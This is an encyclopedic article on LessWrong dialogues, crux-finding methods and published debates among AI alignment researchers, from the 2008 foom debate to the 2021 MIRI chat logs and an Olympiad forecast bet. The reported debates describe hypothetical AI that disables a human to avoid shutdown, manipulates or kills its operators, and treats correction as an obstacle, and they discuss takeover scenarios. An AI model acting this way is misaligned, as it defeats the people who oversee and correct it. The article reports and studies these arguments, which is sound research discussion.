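# LessWrong dialogues and the publishing of written conversations between AI alignment researchers

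## Written conversations, cruxes and how LessWrong works

A LessWrong dialogue is a post on the internet forum LessWrong that two or more invited people write by taking turns. The forum's team released the format in October 2023. Its first users included researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to ensure that very capable AI systems act in line with human values. These researchers had already been publishing their conversations for about fifteen years, as letters, chat logs and transcripts of talks, without a tool made for the purpose. One question about both the new format and the older ones is whether people state their disagreements more sharply when they write to each other than in essays and comments.

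### LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog on how to reason and decide better. His essays drew in readers who cared about AI, and it remained a topic on the site. According to the short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, LessWrong declined after about 2013 and by 2015 had a fraction of its former activity. A full-time team relaunched it on new software in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the site.

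Anyone with an account may submit a post on nearly any topic and comment on other people's posts. Each comment replies to either the post or another comment, so a single post can carry many separate arguments at once, and people can join any of them at any point. Authors with enough standing on the site may delete comments on their own posts or bar particular users from commenting. Late comments are at a disadvantage because, as one reader explained under LessWrong's FAQ for new users, most people look only at the top-scoring comments, so early ones keep collecting votes while good late ones hardly get noticed.

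The votes produce a score called karma. The team asks users to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this" and a downvote as the opposite. Users with a lot of karma cast heavier votes than newcomers, so a post's score usually exceeds the number of people who voted on it. In 2022 the team added a second vote, on whether the reader agrees, for comments but not for posts. The karma of an essay or a dialogue therefore reflects whether readers want to see more like it, but not whether they agree with it. The EA Forum also adopted agreement votes, and according to its guide, they affect neither anyone's karma nor the order in which comments appear.

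The AI Alignment Forum, launched in 2018, is a smaller site that the same team runs on the same database as LessWrong. Its posts appear automatically on LessWrong, and its members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. It keeps a separate karma score. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 estimated that 50 to 100 people could post there without review. It also explained that the founders created the forum because they thought immediate publication and distributed rating would serve a young field better than journals and conferences. A survey of 34 early users gave them some evidence that researchers wanted informal discussion as well as results. On a scale where 4 meant one such post every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1, and new theoretical research averaged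 4.4. The sample was tiny and consisted of people who had already joined, but the result fits the forum's rule of thumb that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome there.

### Five written forms

Most arguments on these sites take the form of an essay with comments, where one author sets out a whole case and readers object to parts of it. In an exchange of essays, the objector replies with a full post, perhaps weeks later, and the first author may answer with another. Each side has room to develop its case, but a misunderstanding in the opening essay can continue for several thousand words before anyone corrects it.

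A chat log is a conversation that people typed in a chat program and later copied into a post. The best known are the conversations that MIRI published from 2021, which took place mostly on Discord. The LessWrong team, in its post on a planned feature called "Debates", described moving them into the site's editor as laborious. An edited interview transcript is a recorded spoken interview that somebody has edited into readable prose.

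From here on, "dialogue" means a post made with the 2023 feature. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, contrasts it with LessWrong's existing posts, which are monologues, and its comment sections, where everyone talks to everyone. A dialogue is a conversation between a few invited people, who may write while they are all online or take turns hours or days apart.

These conversations sometimes include a facilitator, who mainly asks questions and keeps the others on topic. An earlier three-person exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, has a similar role. Whoever is least active watches the other two, works out where they are talking past each other, and offers a translation. That person usually then becomes more central to the conversation, and someone else becomes the observer.

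In a fictional dialogue, one author invents the speakers and writes all their lines. The form is old in philosophy and popular on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky used it for *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. The definition of LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* tag, last edited in 2021, covers only dialogues between invented characters who hold different viewpoints on a real subject. Users have since applied the tag to posts about the 2023 feature as well, so its list of 58 posts mixes the two and can't be used to count either. The difference between invented and real conversations matters a good deal for studying disagreement, because the author of an invented one decides what the opponent concedes and can't have the opponent ask a question the author hasn't thought of.

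### Crux and double crux

In a disagreement, alignment researchers call a claim a "crux" if a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. In an example from the EA Forum, someone might work on AI safety because they believe that AI will transform the world within a few decades, and would move to other work if they stopped believing it.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) built a method on this idea and described it on LessWrong in January 2017. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. The person who accepts A must be someone who would drop it if they came to think B false, and the person who rejects A must be someone who would accept it if they came to think B true. The term "double crux" refers both to B and to the method of searching for it.

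CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone knows whether B is true. The two people now agree that "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", so their disagreement about A has become a factual question about B. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's participant handbook, Duncan Sabien uses a looser definition, in which B only needs to have the potential to change either person's mind. That is a much weaker requirement than B being enough to change their minds, and people who say they have found a crux do not always say which they mean.

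CFAR's own example is a disagreement about school uniforms. Suppose Alice thinks middle-school students should wear them and Bob thinks they should not. Alice's reason is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes, which Bob considers "optimistic bullshit". Alice realizes that she would not want uniforms if they did nothing to soften class distinctions, and Bob realizes that he would put up with them if they did. They have a double crux, but nobody can look up the answer. CFAR's advice at this point is to treat the crux as the new disagreement and search for a claim beneath it that someone could research. Alice first suggests that uniforms would cut bullying by half, but she notices that she does not believe the number and claims only that uniforms reduce open bullying over clothes. Bob doubts even that. The argument about policy has now come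 down to one factual claim, which a school can check by counting such incidents before and after it changes its dress code.

Real beliefs seldom hang from a single thread. CFAR allows for this: a person may have eight reasons of which any five would suffice, and should then just say so. Two people may also differ only in degree, one giving a claim 60 percent and the other 90. Ordinary probability covers these cases. A person's confidence in A is

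P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

where P(A | B) is the confidence they would have in A if they learned that B was true. Say that Alice and Bob agree they would be 90 percent in favour of uniforms if the claim about bullying held up and 20 percent in favour if it did not. Alice gives the claim an 80 percent chance and Bob gives it 20. Alice's confidence in the policy is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and Bob's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The distance between them, 0.42, equals their difference over the claim (0.6) multiplied by the weight that both give it (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7). In CFAR's strict definition that weight is 1. When it is close to zero the two may argue about B all afternoon, and settle it, and hardly move on A.

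It is unclear how often a disagreement has a double crux. A common objection is that when thoughtful people disagree, they tend to do so over many considerations at once, none of them decisive. But *Training Regime Day 9*, a LessWrong post on learning the technique, reports second-hand that CFAR's instructors had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took them more than five hours. Those instructors were trained in the method and had agreed to use it, and Sabien himself notes that it has yet to be formally studied. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Double Crux* suspected that the crux might not contribute much to the method's benefits, and that people gain mainly from having something to do other than try to win.

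### Four tests of a sharp crux statement

The four tests below distinguish well-stated cruxes from poor ones. They were devised for comparing conversations with essays and borrow from CFAR's advice, but neither CFAR nor LessWrong applies them as a set. A crux statement is sharp if it passes all four.

1. Specific: the claim is definite enough to be false.
2. Shared: both parties say that it would move them.
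3. Checkable: somebody names an observation or an argument that would settle it.
4. Quantified: somebody gives a probability, or the size of the change of mind.

The second test guards against objections that nobody's view depends on. A critic often raises a point, gets a full answer, and still rejects the view. The third test allows arguments as well as observations because much of the alignment debate concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, and a proof or a flaw in one may be all that anyone can offer. A story that Sabien takes from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* illustrates the fourth. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA found that his analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent by it.

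CFAR offers the sentence "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" only as a starting point, and it fails all four tests. It doesn't specify which students, how much better or compared with what, so nobody could say what would make it false. Neither party has said that it matters to them, and it includes no observation or number. Alice and Bob might both sign this invented alternative: "If schools that bring in uniforms record at least a fifth fewer incidents of bullying over clothes within two years than similar schools without them, we will both be 90 percent in favour, and otherwise 20 percent; Alice gives that result an 80 percent chance and Bob gives it 20." It passes all four tests, though it is clumsy and the threshold of a fifth is arbitrary. The tests measure how clearly people have stated a disagreement, and a precisely stated crux can still rest on a bad model of bullying.

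The EA Forum's example about transformative AI falls somewhere in the middle. It is fairly specific, at least once someone defines "transformative", and people could check it decades from now. But it is one person's crux rather than a shared one, and it doesn't include a number.

### Why conversation might help, and why it might not

The main reason to expect conversation to work better than essays is that people know the structure of their own beliefs and have to guess at everyone else's. An essayist arguing against a view must guess which reasons for it matter to the people who hold it, and may guess wrong. One commenter under *Announcing Dialogues* wrote that some well-known critiques of the standard case for AI risk seemed to be aimed at people with opinions like his and made some valid points, but did not "really engage with any of my cruxes". In conversation he could have told the critic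 so after the first paragraph. CFAR similarly complains about having to wait politely while someone spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed one's mind.

A partner can also ask about a step the writer skipped. People who have thought about a subject for years leave out whatever has become obvious to them, and general readers cannot stop them to ask. *Announcing Dialogues* claims that explaining something to a particular person feels easier than explaining it to whoever happens to read it, and that readers get the kind of nuance they would otherwise have to overhear in person.

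However, dialogues can get long. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, advised in the same post that people publish after three or four substantial exchanges to keep a dialogue from growing too long. An essayist can delete a line of thought that went wrong, but a dialogue tends to keep it, so the reader follows it too. In a comment on the FAQ, one LessWrong user asked for a feed without dialogues because he preferred the "brevity and coherence" of a single author with a thought to communicate.

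Publishing a dialogue can tempt participants to try to win, because they are searching for cruxes in front of colleagues, some of whom may later decide whom to hire or fund. CFAR describes double crux as the opposite of a public political debate, in which speakers score points and hide in ambiguity. Sabien points out that anyone trying to win has a reason to bury the true crux under a list of eleven supporting points. Participants who change their minds might earn respect on a forum with LessWrong's ideals, but they still have to do so in front of those colleagues.

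Two people discussing a question may also fail to look anything up. A reader of Sabien's chapter recalled arguing with several practitioners of double crux. The question was much like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, when none of them knew any medicine. They searched one another's beliefs for a testable claim instead of opening a textbook.

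## Published exchanges before 2021

Researchers argued about AI risk on a shared blog in 2008, and in a Facebook comment thread and a series of recorded interviews in 2019. All three exchanges were partly about whether people would have time to notice and correct a dangerous AI system before it became too powerful.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on rapid takeoff

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about "foom" on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Foom was their word for an AI improving its own abilities so fast that it overtakes everyone else. They mostly alternated, each answering the other with a full post, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI later collected the series in a free 730-page ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), along with a transcript of a live debate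 from 2011. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) reported on his blog that Yudkowsky thought foom reasonably likely if civilisation did not collapse first, that Hanson thought it quite unlikely, and that both accepted they might be wrong.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince anyone that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nothing. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key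 ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Under Hanson's fourth post, dated 16 November, Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart was the wrong comparison. His own examples of a successful takeover did not include farming or industry. He attributed the difference between human brains and Engelbart's team largely to "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier gains any better than human teams with tools do. This exchange was already close to the centre of the dispute, and about fifty more posts followed.

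In an early post, *Setting the Stage*, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky tried to explain in *True Sources of Disagreement* why he and Hanson still disagreed. He described a walk on which he had asked himself how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights, how much is unavoidable detail, and why he believed his own answer. He wrote that Hanson could hardly have done this introspection for him, and that he presumably had no better access to Hanson's reasons. He guessed that Hanson pictured AIs as sealed boxes much like people, cheaper and more numerous but no faster or smarter.

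Hanson's account, in *Foom Debate, Again*, a later post that the ebook reprints, concerned method. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in the world, but said that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. He argued that expecting a fourth rise from one more factor requires well-tried concepts that show why this factor is special, and he had long warned against relying on "unvetted" concepts.

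Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about a specific forecast with rough numbers. A shared crux is harder to find. The question of large and small insights was a good candidate, since Hanson had built his Engelbart argument on it and Yudkowsky returned to it at the end. But they never turned it into a claim that both agreed would decide the matter, and their final explanations differed.

The forecast could be checked only by waiting. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a much later attempt to score the two men's predictions, draws mainly on the ebook to avoid cherry-picking from either man's record. Readers still disputed the scoring. One commenter on the LessWrong copy would have given Hanson the point on whether AI could do without human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. The same commenter gave Yudkowsky a point because developers mostly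 retrain AI systems from scratch, and thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the other predictions.

### The 2019 Facebook thread on instrumental convergence

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, posted a link there to "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will have reason to seek them. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the point, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to answer it. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team then copied the thread to the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong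 as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

Russell's argument used a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would otherwise stop the robot with probability p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the best choice whenever p is above zero, even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

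Zador questioned whether this was the best choice, since a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. In the same notation, if attacking the human gets the robot destroyed with probability q before it delivers the coffee, pressing the button is worth 1 − q and is the better choice only when q is smaller than p. Russell replied that 2 + 2 does not stop being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Each man was right about his own model. Russell had shown that dangerous behaviour can arise without a built-in drive to dominate, so the lack of such a drive, on which the article relied, does not make a machine safe. Zador was asking how often the behaviour would arise in a world where people can fight back.

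LeCun said he understood the argument but denied that it mattered in practice. He wrote that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He argued that engineers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, and that if this failed, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that an objective would need too many caveats to write in one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe.

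Russell said that engineers build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as an example of a company putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because bad side effects had emerged and people had corrected them.

Bengio did much of what a facilitator would do, though he also argued his own position. He summarised both sides and suggested that the dispute came down to whether people can handle AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. He added that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving that problem and Russell was not. Zador agreed with much of the summary and LeCun corrected two points, but neither adopted the 99.9 percent figure or offered another.

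LeCun came closest to stating a crux, late in the thread. He listed four points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed, among them that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. He said they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that people could not modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence. This is fairly specific, and Russell might have agreed that it was the crux, but Pace's copy contains no answer from him. Only Bengio responds, arguing that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Nobody named an observation that would settle the disagreement. LeCun had said earlier that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" without some visible path to a design for autonomous AI.

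Alex Turner was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared. He assessed it for the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on which older posts have held up. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, he called the debate "really, really confused" and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. He thought the participants should have fixed an environment and their beliefs about which objectives an agent might have, and then argued about how likely seeking power is to be optimal. Turner had a stake in the formal approach, but his complaint fits the exchange between Russell and Zador, who never agreed on a model in which to compare p and q. Another reviewer found the thread useful for learning why some experts were unworried, and said they would never have found it without Pace's copy.

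The copy preserved long, technical turns from people who did not normally write on LessWrong. Pace improved the formatting and fixed some typos, but his version leaves out part of the discussion. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* includes exchanges in which LeCun argues that physics limits intelligence and that larger machines are more vulnerable to attack. Pace's version omits these exchanges and includes the vulnerability argument only as one item in a list. For clarity, the French site's editor left out most of the lesser-known participants, including Mallah and Francesca Rossi. Rossi had asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, and her question appears in that version only as a quotation at the start of Russell's reply.

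### AI Impacts' conversations

In August and September 2019, Asya Bergal and several colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, interviewed people who were relatively hopeful about AI. They published each conversation as a list of participants, a bulleted summary and a transcript. Bergal also wrote short posts about what had struck her.

Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, explained why he was more optimistic than researchers at MIRI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought people should start from a low probability that any given problem will reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth. He also saw several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a further chance to escape harm after something goes wrong. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) lists another disagreement.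 Christiano thought the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism, so most people's lack of worry in 2019 did not show that they would stay unworried as AI approached human-level intelligence.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" at very roughly 90 percent, even without further action by people concerned with the long-term future. This estimate did not take other researchers' opinions into account. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to correct safety problems as they appeared, and he expected them to do so. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, adds that he expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they grew more powerful, a belief she found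 unusual.

Robin Hanson also took part, and recalled that he had entered the subject more than a decade earlier through his exchange with Yudkowsky. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports his view that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime.

Shah's estimate is numerical and fairly specific, and his reason for it can be partly checked, since people can observe whether AI develops gradually and whether researchers fix what goes wrong. The interviews do worst on the second test. The interviewers asked questions but were not there to defend the pessimistic view, so readers learn which claims Christiano thought separated him from MIRI, but not whether MIRI's researchers would have chosen the same ones. Some of those researchers argued with him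 directly in the 2021 Discord logs.

### Consent, editing and lost replies

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for a public blog, so the ebook raised little difficulty over consent. AI Impacts had to be more careful because it hadn't planned to publish its interviews when it held them. It got the speakers' permission and let them edit their transcripts. When a reader asked for the recording of Shah's interview, the reply under the LessWrong copy of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* was that speakers couldn't edit audio in the same way. AI Impacts published Shah's interview twelve weeks after it took place and Hanson's after ten. Pace could publish the Facebook thread faster because anyone could already read it without logging in. He offered to make edits if the people he quoted asked for them, and later wrote that he would seek their legal permission if readers voted the post into a printed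 book.

Editing can also change what a person appears to have claimed. Bergal's short post gives Shah's estimate as a 90 percent chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". Shah's own claim in the summary was narrower, since it concerned only extinction by one route. Under his wording, but not hers, a world in which AI caused some other disaster would count as a success.

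In a friendlier example from the 2008 exchange, Hanson posted a list of factors that decide how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky objected in the comments to Hanson's use of the word "unfriendly", and Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. They cleared up the misunderstanding within a few lines, much faster than an exchange of essays usually allows. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and proposed more, many of which Hanson added. But the ebook prints the revised list of fifteen factors without marking who proposed each one, so a reader can't tell how much of it Hanson believed before Yudkowsky replied.

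The ebook also leaves out nearly everyone else's comments. It reprints the authors' own and links to the original posts for the rest. The four posts that Yudkowsky dated 8 to 11 December 2008 have 208 comments in total on LessWrong, and a reader of the book would have to follow the links to find out whether anyone there had raised a better objection than Hanson's.

The order of replies in the Facebook thread confused even the participants. At one point LeCun told Russell that he could not tell whether a comment was meant for him or for Zador. Pace's copy makes this worse by putting most of the discussion in a single column. Russell's remark that "this seems to be a very weak argument" is apparently a reply to LeCun's line about the sex of angels, but six other comments separate the two, including three by Russell on other subjects.

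## The 2021 MIRI chat logs

In September 2021, researchers at MIRI and several people who disagreed with them began arguing about AI in Discord channels that MIRI had set up for the purpose. Two months later, MIRI started publishing the logs as a series of posts called the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". In them, Christiano and Shah defended against Yudkowsky the optimism they had explained to AI Impacts' interviewers in 2019.

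### How the logs were made

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, argued the pessimistic case. They talked with Christiano, Shah, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of AI progress based on comparisons with biology. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn joined some of the conversations. MIRI's index lists twelve logs from 5 September to 27 November, plus a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks forecasts like Cotra's and an essay by Karnofsky in reply. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the final posts came out at the end of February.

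The main sessions took place in real time. On 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky typed for two blocks of roughly ninety minutes each, stopping at 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time. Each turn shows the speaker's name and the time, so readers can follow who is answering whom much more easily than in the Facebook thread. Where the order of messages was confusing, the editors moved some of them and marked the change with an extra timestamp. They also fixed typos and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but cut nothing of substance. On the series' LessWrong page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. The LessWrong team found converting logs like these laborious, and in 2023 it built a tool for written conversations.

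After each of the first two sessions, Ngo summarised both sides in a Google Doc and Yudkowsky commented on the wording. The editors included the summaries, comments and struck-out words in the posts. Ngo first summarised Yudkowsky as claiming that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, and Ngo changed it to say that they would be very far from adequate on the current trajectory. The change made the claim conditional, and readers can see who asked for it. MIRI's 2013 ebook of the debate with Hanson does not show this kind of correction to Hanson's list of factors.

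Soares facilitated the discussions. He kept time, proposed cruxes and asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky when he suspected a misunderstanding. Between sessions he also wrote several pages restating arguments he thought had not been understood. This made him a participant as well, arguing for his own organisation's view.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on dangerous planners

Yudkowsky began with the view that someone would have to use an AI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He called such a feat a "pivotal act". He expected that once people could build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, the few groups that had it would at best have between three months and two years to do this before others had it too. His standard example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips used to train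 AI. He said he did not plan to do this and used the example to show how much power a pivotal act requires.

Ngo suggested a milder act, which was to use AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than building the tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him.

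Ngo then argued that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Humans evolved under constant pressure to survive, and each generation has to relearn most of what its parents knew because little of it fits in the genome. Developers can train an AI on mathematics without either constraint. As evidence, Ngo cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of goals. Yudkowsky accepted that humans and neural networks differ, but replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that AIs able to do harder work would need deeper ones, which carry over from one task to another. For example, he argued, a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones. Someone who knew enough might deliberately build a system that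 could drive only red cars, but ordinary training would not produce one.

The two came closest to agreeing on mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that people might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover without goals in the outside world. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would switch to that plan at once, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only proofs. Ngo hoped to extend the point from mathematics to science. Yudkowsky answered that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and planning means choosing actions by their expected results. He calls this "consequentialism", in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock," but he felt that the discussion kept coming back to what people would do with the weakened AI.

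Three days later Ngo proposed a different design, a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could turn it into the dangerous planner, without changing anything inside it, by giving it the actual state of the world as its hypothetical. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing nanotechnology spent even 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators, that would be lethal.

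Soares restated Yudkowsky's argument with an analogy. A plan that can steer history to a narrow target has to correct for obstacles, as a laser beam would have to refocus in fog and change direction around mirrors. People trying to switch the AI off or change its goal are also obstacles. The AI's designers therefore want a plan that corrects for nearly every disturbance but ignores these, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for. The argument assumes that only plans this strong can save the world. It doesn't require the AI to have emotions or a wish to survive, which answers LeCun's objection from 2019.

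Soares suspected that the crux was near that claim. He guessed that Ngo expected AIs built from shallow patterns to be enough, while Soares expected a change in kind once AIs could plan well, and thought the real alignment problems would start there. He had earlier proposed that the crux was whether systems capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use their outputs to steer the future. Ngo accepted this crux for alignment research and perhaps some other pivotal acts, but not for all of them. Yudkowsky didn't take it up, but Soares had asked both men not to let the question distract them.

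Both of Soares's cruxes are fairly specific, but neither passes the second test in its original wording, and nobody gave a probability for either. Ngo's own write-up of 25 September, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, contains a prediction that is easier to check. The post starts from the observation that AIs solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less generality than people had expected to need. According to MIRI's summary, Ngo predicted that narrow AI would become superhuman at many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky could accept that prediction and still deny that any such system is enough for a pivotal act.

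The third test caused more trouble. Yudkowsky said several times that he could not convey his view of consequentialism by talking, and that people probably needed homework exercises, which he had not worked out how to write. Ngo offered to stop objecting and just try to learn. Later he suggested that Yudkowsky was relying too much on one very abstract idea, as he had in the debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's impression might be what it feels like to not understand an abstraction, and that Hanson had trusted worse ones. Hanson had complained of "unvetted" concepts in 2008, and in 2021 the two sides still had no agreed way to vet them.

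### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the speed of progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. On 14 September, Yudkowsky typed comments on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" as he read it, and Christiano then joined the chat. MIRI (2021) published the log on 22 November.

Christiano expected a soft takeoff. He thought systems like GPT-3 were already essentially the right technology, and that developers would scale them up over the coming decades with gradual and fairly predictable effects on the world. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff. He thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once somebody worked out how to build it, the result would surprise people and soon be able to save or destroy the world.

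They disagreed even about how to describe this. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from 2021. The two statements are compatible, because on Christiano's view AI transforms the economy well before anyone builds a superintelligence, which could still be long after 2021.

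Much of the argument concerned past jumps in AI performance. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overrated the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat a world champion in 2016. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a picture of how chess programs had improved over time, and whether neural networks made a visible jump in it. Bensinger questioned the relevance of such histories. He argued that an algorithm that can do human-level science on modest computing power is either within reach or it isn't, and he did not see why the usual size of innovations should bear on that.

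New results did not settle much either. In the autumn Yudkowsky mentioned one finding as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano. He then brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But he had trouble working out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number nobody could say how big the jump was.

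Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for bets. Yudkowsky named three events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the alignment problem. He was happy to bet on the third, but recognized that Yudkowsky had almost no way to win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case the winnings would be of little use to him.

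### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano's clearest testable disagreement arose in the comments under one of the published logs in November 2021. It concerned the "IMO grand challenge", a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Yudkowsky had written that he would not be surprised if an AI achieved this in 2024. A commenter told him that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave it about an 8 percent chance by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16 percent, double theirs, and asked for Christiano's.

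Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the forecasts so that both could correct them in advance. He had first said 4 percent, and raised this to 8 percent for gold after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. The final terms were:

| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built beforehand wins gold | below 8% | above 16% |
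| An AI built beforehand solves the hardest problem | below 4% | no number |

The hardest problem usually meant problem 6, but for certain combinations of topics it meant problem 3. Christiano preferred this measure because a machine might reach gold by luck. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and a computer can solve several kinds of problem mechanically. One commenter, a former IMO medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought the gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem was much wider than Christiano's numbers suggested. The commenter argued that a program with dedicated solvers might have scored 35 of 42 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6.

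In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points. The commenter had correctly guessed the score and the missed problem, but had imagined a different kind of program from these language models, which wrote proofs in ordinary prose.

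Some people disagreed about whether this met the terms. The early comments had mixed two deadlines, the end of 2025 and the start of that year's contest. A clarification on the Manifold betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, apparently by Christiano, attributes the confusion to remarks both men made before they settled on a definition. After OpenAI's announcement, one commenter on Christiano's post thought it did not yet count, while another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

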